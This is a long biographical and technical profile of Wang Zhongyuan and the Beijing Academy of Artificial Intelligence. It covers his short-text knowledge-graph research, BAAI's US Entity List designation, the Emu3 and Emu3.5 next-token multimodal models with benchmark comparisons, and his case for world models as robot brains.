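# Wang Zhongyuan, president of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence

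## Wang Zhongyuan's career and the institute he leads

Wang Zhongyuan (王仲远) is a Chinese computer scientist who has headed the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI, 智源研究院) since 2024. BAAI is a non-profit research institute founded in November 2018 and backed by the Beijing city government. It trains AI models and publishes many of them for anyone to download. Its former researchers include the founders of several well-known Chinese AI companies. Before joining BAAI, Wang spent about six years at Microsoft Research Asia in Beijing, then worked at Facebook and at the Chinese internet companies Meituan and Kuaishou. Early in his career, he specialised in getting computers to interpret very short texts. Under him, BAAI has switched from pure language models to models that combine text, images and video, and to models meant to run robots.

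### Short texts and knowledge graphs

Wang studied at Renmin University of China in Beijing. The web directory LabIndex, in *Wang Zhongyuan (王仲远)*, credits him with a bachelor's degree, a master's and a doctorate in computer science there. LabIndex is a weak source for the degrees, but Wang's link to Renmin is well established, because his 2015 papers list him at both Renmin and Microsoft Research.

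Wang joined Microsoft Research Asia in 2010 and took charge of the Microsoft Concept Graph, according to Innovators Under 35's *Zhongyuan Wang* (2018), a profile that accompanied an award from *MIT Technology Review*. The Concept Graph is a knowledge graph, a database of things and the relations between them. A basic entry is a statement such as "Disneyland is a theme park", with a number for how strongly the two are associated.

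The use of such a database is easiest to see in search. Most queries have fewer than five words, follow no grammar and can mean several things. Hua, Wang and colleagues argued in *Short Text Understanding Through Lexical-Semantic Analysis* that statistics drawn from the words alone cannot determine the meaning of such short text, and that a program also needs outside knowledge. Their main example is the query "book disneyland hotel california", from someone who wants a room near the theme park. The paper won the best paper award at the 2015 International Conference on Data Engineering (ICDE).

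The program first has to decide where one term ends and the next begins. Its vocabulary contains "book", "disneyland", "hotel" and "california", but also "hotel california", the Eagles song. A common method at the time was to choose the longest known term, which would have been the song. Hua and colleagues instead drew a graph in which each candidate term is a point. Two terms that share a word cannot both be right, so no line joins them. A line joins every other pair, weighted by the highest relatedness score between any sense of one term and any sense of the other, or by a tiny positive number if the terms are unrelated.

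A valid reading of the query is then a set of points that covers every word and in which each point connects to all the others. This query has two valid readings. One consists of "book", "disneyland" and "hotel california", with three lines between them, and the other consists of the four single words, with six. The program chooses the reading with the highest average weight, because a total would nearly always favour splitting the text into small pieces, which have more lines. It chooses the four single words here because hotels, Disneyland and California are more closely related to one another than any of them is to the rock song "Hotel California".

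The program next determines the type of each word. "Book" can be a verb, a category or a particular item, and the program classifies it as a verb here because of the surrounding words. The last step selects the sense of each name. The database links "disneyland" to "theme park" with weight 0.0351, "amusement park" with 0.0336, "company" with 0.0179, and "park" and "big company" with 0.0178 each. Grouping similar concepts gives 0.0865 for the park and 0.0357 for the company. A second network, which records which concepts tend to appear together, links hotels more closely to theme parks than to companies, so the program selects the park. The park already had the higher weight before the context was used, so this is a fairly easy test. "Watch harry potter" and "read harry potter" are harder because only the verb distinguishes the film from the book.

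*Query Understanding through Knowledge-Based Conceptualization*, a follow-up from the same year with Wang as first author and Zhao among his co-authors, identified a flaw in the three-step design. The clue that "watch" is a verb here is that Harry Potter is a film, but the clue that Harry Potter is a film is that "watch" is a verb. A program that fixes word types before senses cannot use the senses to determine the types. The paper proposed letting all the clues influence one another at once.

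Wang's own contribution to this work is less clear than his Innovators Under 35 profile suggests. The profile credits him with inventing the approach, under the name "Conceptualization". But the earlier paper, *Short Text Conceptualization using a Probabilistic Knowledgebase*, has Yangqiu Song as first author and Zhongyuan Wang as third of five (the second author is Haixun Wang, who also co-wrote both of the 2015 papers). The prize-winning paper lists Wen Hua first and Zhongyuan Wang second. Still, he was a leading member of a productive group in his first job.

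### Facebook, Meituan and Kuaishou

Wang moved to Facebook in 2016 as a research scientist and led a team that built an entity-linking service, which finds names in text and matches each one to the database entry it refers to. Innovators Under 35 calls it the largest service of its kind in the world and one of Facebook's most important language tools, but gives no figures, and award profiles tend to be generous to their subjects.

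In 2018 he joined Meituan, then called Meituan-Dianping, a Chinese platform for food delivery, restaurant reviews and travel, as head of its search and language-processing department. There he built Meituan Brain, a knowledge graph of food and entertainment, from billions of customer reviews of restaurants, travel destinations and entertainment venues. Like search queries, reviews are short, informal and full of names that mean something only to people who know the place. If a diner writes that the fish was too salty, a program that can link the remark to that dish at that restaurant can use it when somebody else searches for the dish. Meituan used the graph to improve search and recommendations, advise restaurant owners on winning customers, and help its finance teams find fraud rings.

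Wang firmly believed in the method at the time. He thought that deep learning imitated without understanding, and that the best remedy was to put common sense and encyclopaedic facts into a graph and build a reasoning system on top. Large language models have since learned much of that knowledge from raw text, and Wang has changed his approach along with the field.

Wang next worked at Kuaishou, a short-video company. LabIndex lists him as a technical vice-president there from 2020 to 2024, in charge of five departments. Wang has confirmed the rank in a long interview with 贝壳财经, the business desk of the *Beijing News*. *AI浪潮录｜王仲远* (2026) describes him as a former vice-president of a big internet company, which it doesn't name. Neither source records what he built there, so the Kuaishou years add little to an assessment of his work.

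### The move to BAAI

Wang became president of BAAI in early 2024, succeeding Huang Tiejun (黄铁军), a professor of computer science at Peking University. The year is reliable, since 贝壳财经 reports it and Wang answered questions that assumed it. Only LabIndex gives the month, February.

Wang traces the move to ChatGPT, which he says shook him after a career in language processing. In 2023 he taught a class on AI at a primary school, where a third-grade girl asked what was left for children to learn if AI could do everything. He had expected human-level AI to take forty or fifty years and now thought it might take four or five. He reasoned that if the technology was going to change society that much, the useful work lay in research and in making sure that AI did good, so he went back to a laboratory. He gave this account almost three years later, as the head of an institute with a mission to promote,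 but it fits the fact that he left a senior post in industry when language models were at their most fashionable there.

BAAI has both a president (院长) and a chairman (理事长), and English sources often confuse the two. Wang says the president is responsible for running the institute under the leadership of a council. The chairman heads that council. Huang moved up to chairman, and 贝壳财经's *为什么智源是中国AI的黄埔军校？* (2026), a video report from June, lists him in that post and Wang as president. An earlier chairman was Zhang Hongjiang (张宏江), a former Microsoft scientist and chief executive of the software company Kingsoft. SCAI's *Dr Hong Jiang Zhang*, a speaker's page from a Singapore conference on AI, still lists him as chairman. The Wire China's *China's AI Industry* calls Huang both "dean", another translation of 院长, and "former president" in a single entry. Huang also gives interviews on robots,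 machine consciousness and safety, such as *70分钟深度对话黄铁军* (2026) with the technology site 智东西, and his opinions there should not be attributed to Wang.

### What kind of institute BAAI is

BAAI describes itself as a hub between universities and industry, with leading AI companies, universities and research institutes among its founding members. One of its stated aims is to make Beijing a leading global centre of AI. Legally, it is a "private non-enterprise unit" (民办非企业单位), a Chinese form for non-profit bodies outside the state, according to LabIndex's *BAAI*, which lists Baidu, ByteDance, Xiaomi, Megvii and Wang's former employer Meituan as founding members. "Government-backed" is a safer description than The Wire China's "state-run", because the institute has this legal form but is supported by both the city and Haidian district, where it has its offices. When its annual conference opened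 in June 2025, the mayor, Yin Yong, gave an address on Beijing's AI policy, as Beijing Daily reported in *BAAI Conference 2025 Opens, Yin Yong Attends and Delivers Remarks* (2025).

The directory LabIndex estimates BAAI's annual budget at 3 to 5 billion yuan, or roughly $420 million to $700 million, but it gives no source, so the figure deserves little weight. Wang told 贝壳财经 that companies that grew out of BAAI bring it new research funds, and that its resources are limited. LabIndex also counts about 300 researchers who receive support through a scholars' programme, which is not a count of BAAI's staff. The institute's conference is the most visible measure of its reach. More than 10,000 people registered to attend the eighth one in person in June 2026, according to *“AI春晚”智源大会主角更替继续，AI狂潮寻找下一站* (2026), a report in the Chinese business daily 每日经济新闻.

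BAAI became known before Wang arrived, through its WuDao (悟道) language models of 2021. WuDao 2.0 had 1.75 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. This was ten times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3 had and, according to the directory LabIndex, more than any other model of the time. In the directory's assessment, BAAI trained it on far too little data for its size. In 2022 DeepMind researchers showed with their Chinchilla model that a smaller model trained on more data can outperform a larger one, and BAAI stopped competing on size. WuDao 3.0, released in 2023, was a family of much smaller models that other people could run on ordinary hardware.

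The people who passed through may matter more than the models. 邱 (2026), in *专访智源研究院院长王仲远*, an interview for the technology site 36Kr, names four founders who did research at BAAI:

| Founder | Company | Main business |
|---|---|---|
| Tang Jie (唐杰) | Zhipu (智谱) | Language models |
| Yang Zhilin (杨植麟) | Moonshot AI (月之暗面) | The Kimi chatbot and its models |
| Liu Zhiyuan (刘知远) | ModelBest (面壁智能) | Small language models |
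| Wang He (王鹤) | Galbot (银河通用) | Robots |

Zhipu has since listed its shares. Journalists call BAAI the Whampoa of Chinese AI, after the military academy that trained a generation of Chinese officers. Wang had little to do with this, since founders from Moonshot, Zhipu and ModelBest were already the stars of BAAI's 2024 conference, in his first year. Wang says that BAAI takes on what universities cannot do and companies will not, and hands a project over once the market can support it. Huang used nearly the same words in a 2025 interview summarised in Peking University Brain-inspired Lab's *News & Updates* (2025), and added that incubating companies is only a by-product.

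Wang has changed the direction of BAAI's research. In *专访智源王仲远* (2026), an interview with the business news site Jiemian (界面新闻), he said that BAAI finished exploring large language models two years earlier, passed the work to companies, and no longer does pure language-model research. Work on Emu3 and the WuJie series took its place. The institute's senior researchers meet at least twice a year to debate where AI is heading, and Wang concedes that their bets may be wrong. He has also promoted very young people, including Chen Boyuan (陈博远), who is 22 and heads one of the new research centres. When 贝壳财经 asked whether losing so many founders was a pity, he said BAAI was happy whether people stayed to do research or left to build companies on their results. In answer to a later question, he said the most important thing the job had taught him was to let go, meaning not to insist that talented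 people stay. He would like people one day to regard BAAI, like Microsoft Research Asia, as a cradle of talent.

### The US Entity List

On 25 March 2025, about a year into Wang's presidency, the US Commerce Department put BAAI on its Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that American suppliers may not freely sell to. In its notice, *Additions to the Entity List* (2025), the department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, said that BAAI and a second Beijing firm, Beijing Innovation Wisdom Technology, had acquired or tried to acquire American goods "in support of China's military modernization". Specifically, it said the two had "developed large artificial intelligence (AI) models and advanced computing chips for defense purposes".

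The bureau published no evidence for this and did not say which of the two had done what, so outsiders cannot tell whether the charge concerns WuDao, a later model or work that BAAI never made public. A listing requires reasonable cause to believe, based on "specific and articulable facts", that an organisation acts against US security or foreign policy interests or poses a significant risk of doing so. This standard is much lower than proof. A committee of officials from several departments can add names by majority vote but must vote unanimously to remove them.

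Anyone who wants to send BAAI any item covered by US export rules now needs a licence, which the bureau presumes it will refuse. For ten other companies in the same notice, including subsidiaries of the server maker Inspur, the bureau set a stricter policy of outright denial. BAAI also received a footnote 4 designation, which extends the licence requirement to certain goods made outside the United States and makes it harder to avoid the rules by buying through a third country. For a laboratory that trains large models, the obvious loss is advanced AI chips. LabIndex reports, again without a source, that BAAI has since launched a project to build a cluster of 100,000 Chinese-made chips.

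BAAI was one of 80 names the bureau listed that day, according to its press release, *Commerce Further Restricts China’s Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Computing Capabilities* (2025). Caixin's *U.S. Adds Dozens More Chinese Firms to Trade Blacklist* (2025) counted 54 Chinese companies and research institutions, the first additions of Donald Trump's second term. The listing restricts what others may ship to BAAI, but it does not stop BAAI from publishing models or foreigners from downloading them. It also did not cut the institute off from Western scientists, and ten weeks later Yoshua Bengio and Richard Sutton, who have both won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, gave keynote speeches at its conference.

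## BAAI's open models and the case for one model of text, images and video

BAAI's biggest research bet under Wang is that one network can understand and produce text, images and video by learning only to predict the next token. A token is the unit a model reads, either a piece of text or a code for a patch of a picture. Language models such as the one behind ChatGPT already do this with words. In October 2024 BAAI released Emu3 to show that the method also works for pictures and video. Xinhua's *Chinese developer launches multimodal model unifying video, image, text* (2024) quotes Wang as calling next-token prediction "a powerful paradigm for multimodal models", meaning models that handle several kinds of data.

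Most developers at the time used different methods for each task. To make pictures, they used diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until an image appears. To answer questions about pictures, they attached a separate vision network, often OpenAI's CLIP, to a finished language model. Wang's case for a single method is mostly about engineering. He told 华 (2024), in *原生多模态世界模型Emu3发布*, that Emu3 could let developers build their infrastructure around one technical approach, and that such a simple design would be easier to turn into products. The chips and software that companies already use for language models would then work for video too.

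Both Emu papers list BAAI researcher Xinlong Wang as project lead, and Wang Zhongyuan and BAAI chairman Huang Tiejun among the senior leads.

### How Emu3 turns a picture into tokens

Xinlong Wang, Xiaosong Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Emu3*, begin with a tokenizer, a smaller network that learns to compress an image into a grid of codes and to rebuild the image from them. It shrinks width and height by a factor of eight, so each code covers a patch of roughly 8 by 8 pixels. For an image 512 pixels on each side, the sum is:

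(512 ÷ 8) × (512 ÷ 8) = 64 × 64 = 4,096 tokens

Each token is one of 32,768 codes in a codebook and takes 15 bits to store, so the whole image fits into about 7.7 kilobytes, roughly a hundredth of the raw pixel data. The compression loses some detail, which the main network never receives.

For video, the tokenizer also merges every four frames, so a four-frame clip at this size takes 4,096 tokens as well. Emu3 makes five-second videos at 24 frames per second. Each video therefore has 120 frames, or 30 groups of four, which take 122,880 tokens at 512 pixels. The network can hold 131,072 tokens at once, so five seconds of video nearly fill it.

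The team then arranged the tokens like a document. The caption comes first, followed by a line of plain text with the resolution (and, for video, the frame rate and length), and then the picture's tokens row by row. Special markers show where the picture starts and ends and where each row and frame ends. In part of the data the caption comes after the picture, which trains the network to describe pictures as well as generate them. In Huanqiu's *以统一架构让AI学会“接龙”*, Huang compares the task to a game in which players continue a song lyric, with "digital building blocks" in place of words.

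The network has 8 billion parameters and nearly the same design as Meta's language model Llama 2. It started from scratch and trained on one objective, the standard loss for language models:

loss = −Σ wᵢ · log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here xᵢ is the token that came next, p is the probability the network gave it, and wᵢ is a weight, 1 for text and 0.5 for images. If the network gave the right token a probability of one quarter, the loss is about 1.39 for a text token and 0.69 for an image token. The lower weight is meant to keep images from dominating the loss, but it only partly offsets their length. The tokens of a 512-pixel image still have a total weight of 2,048, compared with 50 for a fifty-token caption.

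To generate an image, Emu3 reads the prompt, calculates a probability for every possible next code, picks one at random from the 16,384 most likely, adds it to the sequence and repeats the process. When the grid is full, the tokenizer's decoder turns it back into pixels. A 720 × 720 pixel image takes 90 × 90 = 8,100 rounds.

Emu3 used a single design and a shared main stage of training, but the team then tuned one version to make pictures and another to answer questions about them. The results below come from these separately tuned versions.

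### The case for diffusion, and how Emu3 compared

Emu3 generates an image one token at a time, although images have no natural first token, and it cannot revise a patch it has already drawn. A diffusion model works on the whole image at every step, so it can still correct any part at the end. Diffusion also needs far fewer steps, typically dozens instead of thousands, and does not have to compress the image into codes from a fixed list. A hybrid can use diffusion for images and keep next-token prediction for text, where it clearly works. One such hybrid, Transfusion, beat Emu3 on two of the tests in the 2024 paper.

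| Test | Emu3 | Rivals |
|---|---|---|
| GenEval (short image prompts) | 0.54, or 0.66 with rewritten prompts | SDXL 0.55, Transfusion 0.63, Stable Diffusion 3 0.74 |
| DPG-Bench (long image prompts) | 80.6 | SDXL 74.7, DALL-E 3 83.5 |
| FID on MSCOCO (likeness to real photos, lower is better) | 12.8 | PixArt-alpha 7.3, Transfusion 6.8 |
| VBench (video) | 81.0 | OpenSora 1.2 79.8, Gen-3 82.3 |
| SEED-Bench (questions about images) | 68.2 | LLaVA-1.6 64.7 |
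| MMBench (questions about images) | 58.5 | LLaVA-1.6 67.4 |

BAAI's main claim was that Emu3 surpassed SDXL, a well-known version of Stable Diffusion. On the GenEval benchmark, this is true only if another model, GPT-4V, first expands Emu3's prompts, and SDXL had no such help. The team argues that short prompts understate Emu3's ability because it learned from long machine-written captions. DPG-Bench supports this, since its prompts are long and Emu3 beat SDXL there without a rewriter. People also preferred Emu3 to SDXL in a test with 100 prompts and three voters for each, and rated it level with DALL-E 3.

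The video score is weaker evidence because the team ran the clips through two further models, one to steady them and one to sharpen them, before scoring them on VBench. Emu3's videos had the most movement in the comparison but were the worst at showing the human action in the prompt, scoring 77.7 when every rival scored at least 86.

Emu3 performed respectably across tasks but trailed the best specialized models. The result was still notable because earlier models that relied only on next-token prediction had been much worse at generating images. Meta's Chameleon, for example, scored 0.39 on GenEval.

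*Nature* published the research in February 2026 as "Multimodal learning with next-token prediction for large multimodal models", according to Geopolitechs' translated interview *BAAI Chairman Huang Tiejun*. The paper adds a robot test. BAAI turned Emu3 into a vision-language-action model, which converts camera images and an instruction into movements, and tried it on CALVIN, a benchmark of long chains of manipulation tasks. Huang says it did as well as models designed for robots. BAAI had finished this work in 2024 and had already replaced Emu3 by the time the paper appeared.

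### What Emu3.5 changed

*Emu3.5* (Emu3.5 Team, 2025) presented the successor in October 2025, a model with 34 billion parameters, about four times as many as Emu3. The team began with the weights of Qwen3, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, so Emu3.5 had been trained on text before it was trained on images. A new tokenizer shrinks each side of an image by a factor of 16 instead of 8, which cuts a 512-by-512-pixel image from 4,096 tokens to 1,024. A codebook four times as large makes up for part of the lost detail.

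The training data changed even more. BAAI gathered about 63 million internet videos averaging 6.5 minutes, or some 790 years of footage. Software cut each video into scenes, kept a few still frames from each, transcribed the speech, and put the frames and words in a single chronological sequence. These sequences made up 55 per cent of a training run of about 13 trillion tokens. Unlike a captioned photograph, a cooking video shows steps in order while somebody explains the reasons for them. After this run, BAAI trained the model further on tasks such as editing images and illustrating instructions. It then used reinforcement learning, in which other programs scored the output for appearance, legible lettering and fit with the prompt.

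Speed was the method's worst practical problem. Emu3.5 took 512 seconds to generate a 1,024-pixel image one token at a time. To fix this, the team used Discrete Diffusion Adaptation, which starts with noise in all 4,096 positions and refines them together over a series of passes. The model can now use every other patch in the picture when it generates a patch, including those below it. It still generates text one token at a time. The new method cut the time for the same image to 22 seconds. On BAAI's optimised software, it took 10 seconds, compared with 120 for the old method. Quality hardly suffered, with the GenEval score staying at 0.86 and the DPG-Bench score falling from 88.3 to 87.5.

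This is a form of diffusion, as its name indicates. Emu3.5 has two more diffusion parts. One is an optional image decoder, which BAAI built from Stable Diffusion 3.5. In a test of how much lettering is preserved when an image is tokenized and reconstructed, the decoder raised the share from 41.5 to 51.1 per cent. The other part fills in the motion between Emu3.5's still frames to make continuous video. The 2024 paper was subtitled "Next-Token Prediction is All You Need", but a year later BAAI's best system needed diffusion to generate images quickly, sharpen them and produce continuous video. Nearly all of the training was still next-token prediction, since the switch to parallel image generation took only a few billion extra tokens. But this combination of methods is close to what advocates of hybrid models had recommended.

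| Test | Emu3.5 | Closest rival |
|---|---|---|
| OneIG-Bench, English (making images) | 0.564 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image 0.550 |
| OneIG-Bench, Chinese | 0.529 | Qwen-Image 0.548 |
| CVTG-2K (share of words drawn correctly) | 0.912 | GPT-Image-1 0.857 |
| ImgEdit (editing) | 4.41 | Qwen-Image-Edit-2509 4.35 |
| GEdit-Bench (editing) | 7.59 | Qwen-Image-Edit 7.56 |

The lead in drawing English text is clear, but the leads in editing are small, and OpenAI's models graded both editing tests. Even so, an open model had matched Google's and OpenAI's image models of the time. The paper includes no comparison on understanding images. Half of BAAI's thesis is that the network that draws images can also interpret them, and the evidence for that is still Emu3's mixed scores from 2024.

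BAAI also calls Emu3.5 a "world model", meaning one that predicts how a situation will change, and says it learned this from video. BAAI tested the claim by having ChatGPT compare Emu3.5's illustrated sequences with those of Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. Emu3.5 won 49 per cent of the storytelling comparisons and lost 41 per cent, and won 52 per cent of those for how-to guides and lost 39 per cent. The margins were wider for exploring a virtual scene (66 to 34) and for robot manipulation (67 to 31). BAAI had specially trained Emu3.5 for both of these tasks, using 973,000 examples for the robot task. The test used no real robots, and ChatGPT judged whether the pictures looked right.

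The data is also a limit, because the software kept an average of only 0.27 frames per second, or one about every 3.7 seconds. A glass falling off a table hits the floor in under half a second, so most of this footage would show it whole and then broken, without the fall. Frames this far apart are enough to learn the order of steps in a recipe, but probably not how objects move. The team lists the new abilities as "under-evaluated". BAAI's later work on robots takes up the problem of learning motion under the name next-state prediction.

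### Huang's claim about the path to general AI

Wang has said that Emu3 opens up prospects for general AI. Huang goes much further in the interview that Geopolitechs translated. He says that people have found the path to artificial general intelligence (AGI) in next-token prediction with a transformer, the network design behind today's language models. He defines AGI as a system that can do as wide a variety of tasks as humans can, and he thinks that by this definition it already exists to some extent.

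Wang argues that every intelligent system uses the past to infer the future, and that next-token prediction does this with any data that can be put into a sequence, from robot actions to molecular measurements. He says diffusion makes realistic pictures but does not capture how the things in them relate, and that it cannot handle language. When the interviewer objects that nobody understands why large models work, Wang replies that the Wright brothers flew before anyone had a mature theory of flight. He also concedes that it is "still just our belief" that next-token prediction extends to all kinds of data.

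The published results only partly support the belief. They show that the method carries over from text to images, video and simulated robot tasks at a competitive level, which many researchers had doubted, but not that it is the only path, as Huang maintains. Transfusion's better scores are evidence against that claim. Emu3.5 also weakens his view of diffusion, because it drew almost as well after BAAI converted it to a diffusion procedure. The argument from prediction is weaker than he suggests, because a diffusion model can also generate future frames from past ones.

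Huang adds that Emu3.5 began to capture physical cause and effect as its size and data grew. But BAAI changed the size, data, tokenizer and starting weights together, so outsiders can't tell which change produced the improvement.

Better support comes from Baidu, a founding member of BAAI but one that trains its own models. *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (Haifeng Wang and colleagues, February 2026) describes a Baidu model that also understands and generates several kinds of data by predicting what comes next. It has more than a trillion parameters, far more than Emu3.5, and the team calls it the first of its kind at production scale. Huang had said that companies would follow once BAAI had proved the approach. Baidu's model suggests that the approach is commercially serious and that organisations with more computing power have taken the lead. Emu3.5's own comparisons are with models from 2025,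 so they give little indication of where it would rank at the end of 2026.

### The other releases, and why BAAI gives them away

Since June 2025 BAAI has grouped its main models under the name WuJie (悟界), the successor to WuDao. LabIndex lists four: Emu3, Brainμ for neuroscience, RoboBrain 2.0 for robots and OpenComplex2 for the life sciences. Emu3 had come out eight months before the launch, which was therefore partly a relabelling. The slogan at BAAI's conference a year later was a "three-body" interaction between AI, the physical world and the life sciences, according to 雷峰网's *2026北京智源大会开幕* (2026).

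BAAI's most widely used release is probably BGE, a family of embedding models. These turn text into lists of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A search engine can then find a page that answers a query even if the two share no words. Wang worked on a similar problem at Microsoft, but Shitao Xiao leads the BGE work. LabIndex ranks BGE among the most downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, but gives no figures.

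FlagEval is BAAI's set of tests for comparing models, and FlagOpen is its collection of open software. The most strategically valuable part is FlagOS, which lets the same model run on different makers' chips. Chinese laboratories often have to mix chips from several suppliers, and BAAI has had more reason than most to care about this since the US listing. According to the directory, FlagOS 2.0 runs the pool of Chinese chips that BAAI is assembling in Beijing. The Emu3.5 paper offers firmer evidence that the software is useful, because the team trained the model on FlagScale, a related BAAI framework, and owed much of its speed to that framework.

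"Open source" means less in AI than in ordinary software. People's Daily Online's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) explains that it mainly refers to open weights, which means anyone can download the finished model. BAAI usually offers more than that. It released Emu3's vision tokenizer when, the team says, no comparable one was public. For Emu3.5, it promised to release the model, tokenizer, training methods and data-preparation pipeline. It did not list the 63 million training videos, some of which came through partnerships with other organisations, so outsiders can use and modify Emu3.5 but could not rebuild it.

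Huang explained BAAI's openness to Beijing Daily by saying that a technology with such wide effects can realise its full power to innovate only if it is open. The institute decided to share its results in October 2020, when it gathered about 100 researchers to build WuDao. Wang publicly argued for Emu3 on the grounds of cheaper infrastructure and easier product development. Free release also suits his view that BAAI should hand work over once the market can support it. But it means that BAAI cannot control what others do with the weights, which matters for the safety limits he has since endorsed.

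Openness set BAAI apart in 2020 but no longer does. In July 2026 Moonshot AI, whose founder had worked on WuDao, announced Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters, about eighty times as many as Emu3.5.

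## Wang's case for world models as the brains of robots

Wang thinks that robots need a new kind of base model, one that predicts what will physically happen next instead of the next word. BAAI calls this next-state prediction and promoted it in January 2026 in its annual forecast, *2026 Top Ten AI Technology Trends*. Zhang (2026), in *China’s BAAI Sees AI Shifting From Language Models to Physical World Understanding*, quotes Wang as saying that the field is moving "from predicting the next word to predicting the next state of the world". Wang gave the full argument that June, around BAAI's conference, in interviews with 36Kr and the technology outlet TMTPost (钛媒体), the second published as *智源王仲远：世界模型是通往物理AGI之桥*.

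### The argument

Wang told 36Kr that most robot models work in one setting and wait for instructions. A robot that sees a parcel, grips it and puts it in the right place can earn money, and a vision-language-action (VLA) model or something simpler may be enough to run it. But these robots generalise poorly, so engineers have to tackle each setting separately. Wang also says that VLA models handle long tasks and physical laws badly, and that they are often too large to react quickly enough for a moving robot.

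He then argues that a robot has to predict the results of its actions before it chooses one. He compares this to Doctor Strange, the film character who looks through possible futures and picks the best. Beijing Daily gives the example of a girl asleep with her bedroom door open while somebody washes dishes noisily in the kitchen. Her father waves a hand without speaking, and her mother gets up and closes the door. A robot in the mother's place would have to connect the noise, the sleeping child and the gesture, and predict that closing that door would help. It would then have to check the result and predict again.

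Wang concludes that the next base model should learn to predict physical states. The difference from a language model is easy to write down:

language model: p(next token | earlier tokens)

next-state model: p(next state | current state, action)

Both premises are plausible, but they don't establish the conclusion. Even if a robot needs to predict results, it may not need a new base model to do so. A language model that has learned from enough text, images and video might predict them well enough, and a robot that can try something, see what happens and correct itself has less need to predict. Most of the disagreement with Wang is about whether his conclusion follows from the premises.

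### Four tests and a falling cup

Wang sets four tests for a true world model. Its predictions must be physically correct, including for light, gravity and fluids. A video generator can produce a herd of flying pigs, and Wang warns that a robot with such a brain might think it was Iron Man. The model must also trace effects to the actions that caused them. It must stay consistent over long periods. For example, if a camera turns away for twenty seconds from a bottle filling with water beside a clock, the clock should be twenty seconds ahead and the bottle correspondingly fuller when it turns back. Finally, the model must generalise, so that it can serve robots, physical simulation and scientific prediction.

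Wang illustrates cause and effect with a cup that falls with or without its lid. Suppose a robot is about to knock a cup of water off a table 75 centimetres high. The fall takes about √(2 × 0.75 ÷ 9.8) = 0.39 seconds either way, so a model can predict it perfectly while ignoring the lid. The lid matters when the cup lands. If the lid holds, the robot has one object to pick up. Without a lid, the water spreads over an area that depends on whether the floor is tile or carpet, and somebody may slip.

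Few robots could catch the cup in 0.39 seconds, so the prediction is useful only if it comes before the cup falls and changes what the robot does, for example by making it move the open cup away from the edge first. A model could be tested by changing only the lid, or only the action, and checking whether the predicted outcome changes as it should, which a realistic video of one falling cup would not show.

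The tests have no pass marks. Wang says the most direct check is to put a model on a robot and see whether it can do tasks outside its training data and make sensible decisions in complex settings. This standard is fair, and researchers can apply it to his rivals' models as well as BAAI's.

### Wang's objections to four approaches

Researchers do not agree on a definition of a world model. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) points out that Ha and Schmidhuber's 2018 model already predicted the next state of an environment from its current state and an action. Wang's formula is therefore not new, but he wants to make one such model general enough for every setting. He sorts current work into four approaches and considers each inadequate.

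Wang classes Google's Gemini 3 and VLA models as **language-centred models** because they map everything else into the space of language. In his view, they learn the world as people describe it and do not understand physical consequences. Defenders of such models answer that the name "language model" is out of date. The MIT essay *Robot-Use Agents* says agents such as Claude evolved from language models but "now operate over other modalities as well". Wang agrees with Yann LeCun, the Turing Award winner and longtime critic of language models, about their limits, but says that abandoning language would mean abandoning the physical common sense people have recorded in it.

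Wang objects most firmly to **video generators such as OpenAI's Sora**. He told 钛媒体 that these models predict pixels and learn partly from feature films and science fiction, so objects vanish and liquids move wrongly. OpenAI had described Sora as a "world simulator", and Wang blames that phrase for much of the confusion about world models. Chen Jianyu, founder of the Beijing robot company Robot Era, defends learning from video. "Video contains much richer information about physical interactions," he says in Liu (2026), *Robot Era founder backs world models as embodied AI race heats up*, and he considers it closer than language to how robots perceive things. Wang partly agrees. He calls video the easiest data to scale up and says researchers have not yet extracted all the physics in it, but he objects to training models to predict pixels. *The Flip Test* (2026), a paper from November, supports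 him, concluding that video world models fail to learn the state of the world.

**3D reconstruction.** Marble, from Fei-Fei Li's company World Labs, turns a single picture into a lasting 3D environment that a user can explore. Wang thinks it suits games and digital replicas of real places, but he distinguishes geometry from physical state. A perfect 3D model of the cup would not include its weight or whether its lid is tight. Li has written that a full world model should output the next state when given an action, which is close to Wang's standard. They differ mainly on whether to begin with space.

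LeCun's JEPA models predict a compressed representation of a video, not its pixels. Wang objects that changes in a visual representation are not the same as changes under physical laws. LeCun argues that most visual detail is unpredictable and irrelevant, so a model should be free to ignore it and predict what matters. This is a good answer, and one version, V-JEPA 2, has planned simple pick-and-place movements for real robot arms after training on about 62 hours of robot video. Wang's objection also applies to his own project, which predicts changes in a compressed representation too.

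### BAAI's alternative

BAAI is trying to combine the language-centred approach with LeCun's. The model compresses all its inputs into one latent space, an internal representation that separate decoders turn into words, pictures or robot movements. 36Kr compares the latent space to scratch paper on which the robot keeps notes in a private code. The robot can use the same notes to draw the next scene, act, or work out an object's position and the force needed.

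Wang told 钛媒体 that this approach continues the training idea of Emu3.5. The joint training on text, images and video does carry over. But Emu3 and Emu3.5 predict image tokens, and Wang now wants a model to predict physical states, with pictures as only one way of expressing them. By his own classification, much of what the Emu models learned was how the world looks. Changing what the model predicts is a bigger departure than he suggests.

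He also admits that the approach does not fully work yet. He declines to define it as a fifth category for now, and hopes to have it working when BAAI presents its results in 2027 or 2028. Others are already working on similar approaches. *Physical AI* (2026), an October survey, groups world models by how they represent the state of the world, and one group is unified multimodal architectures.

### From RoboBrain to RoboBrain 2.5

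BAAI's robot models began as language-centred systems. *RoboBrain* (Ji, Tan and colleagues, 2025), which Wang co-authored, describes a model that connects a vision network to Alibaba's language model Qwen2.5 and has about 8 billion parameters in all. The model takes images or video and an instruction. When asked to pour tea, it writes a plan (approach the teapot and lift it, move the spout over the cup, tilt), draws a box around the part to grip, and marks a path for the hand as points on the image. A separate controller has to move the robot.

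To train it, the team took 51,403 recordings of 12 kinds of robot successfully completing tasks from an existing collection. Google's Gemini broke each task into steps, three people corrected the results, and the team used templates to turn them into just over a million questions and answers. The model's average precision at finding the graspable part of an object was 27.1 per cent, which was low but more than double the 12.5 for Qwen2-VL and 9.8 for LLaVA-NeXT. Refinements to the path drawing cut its error from 0.191 to 0.109 on a measure that compares the shapes of two paths.

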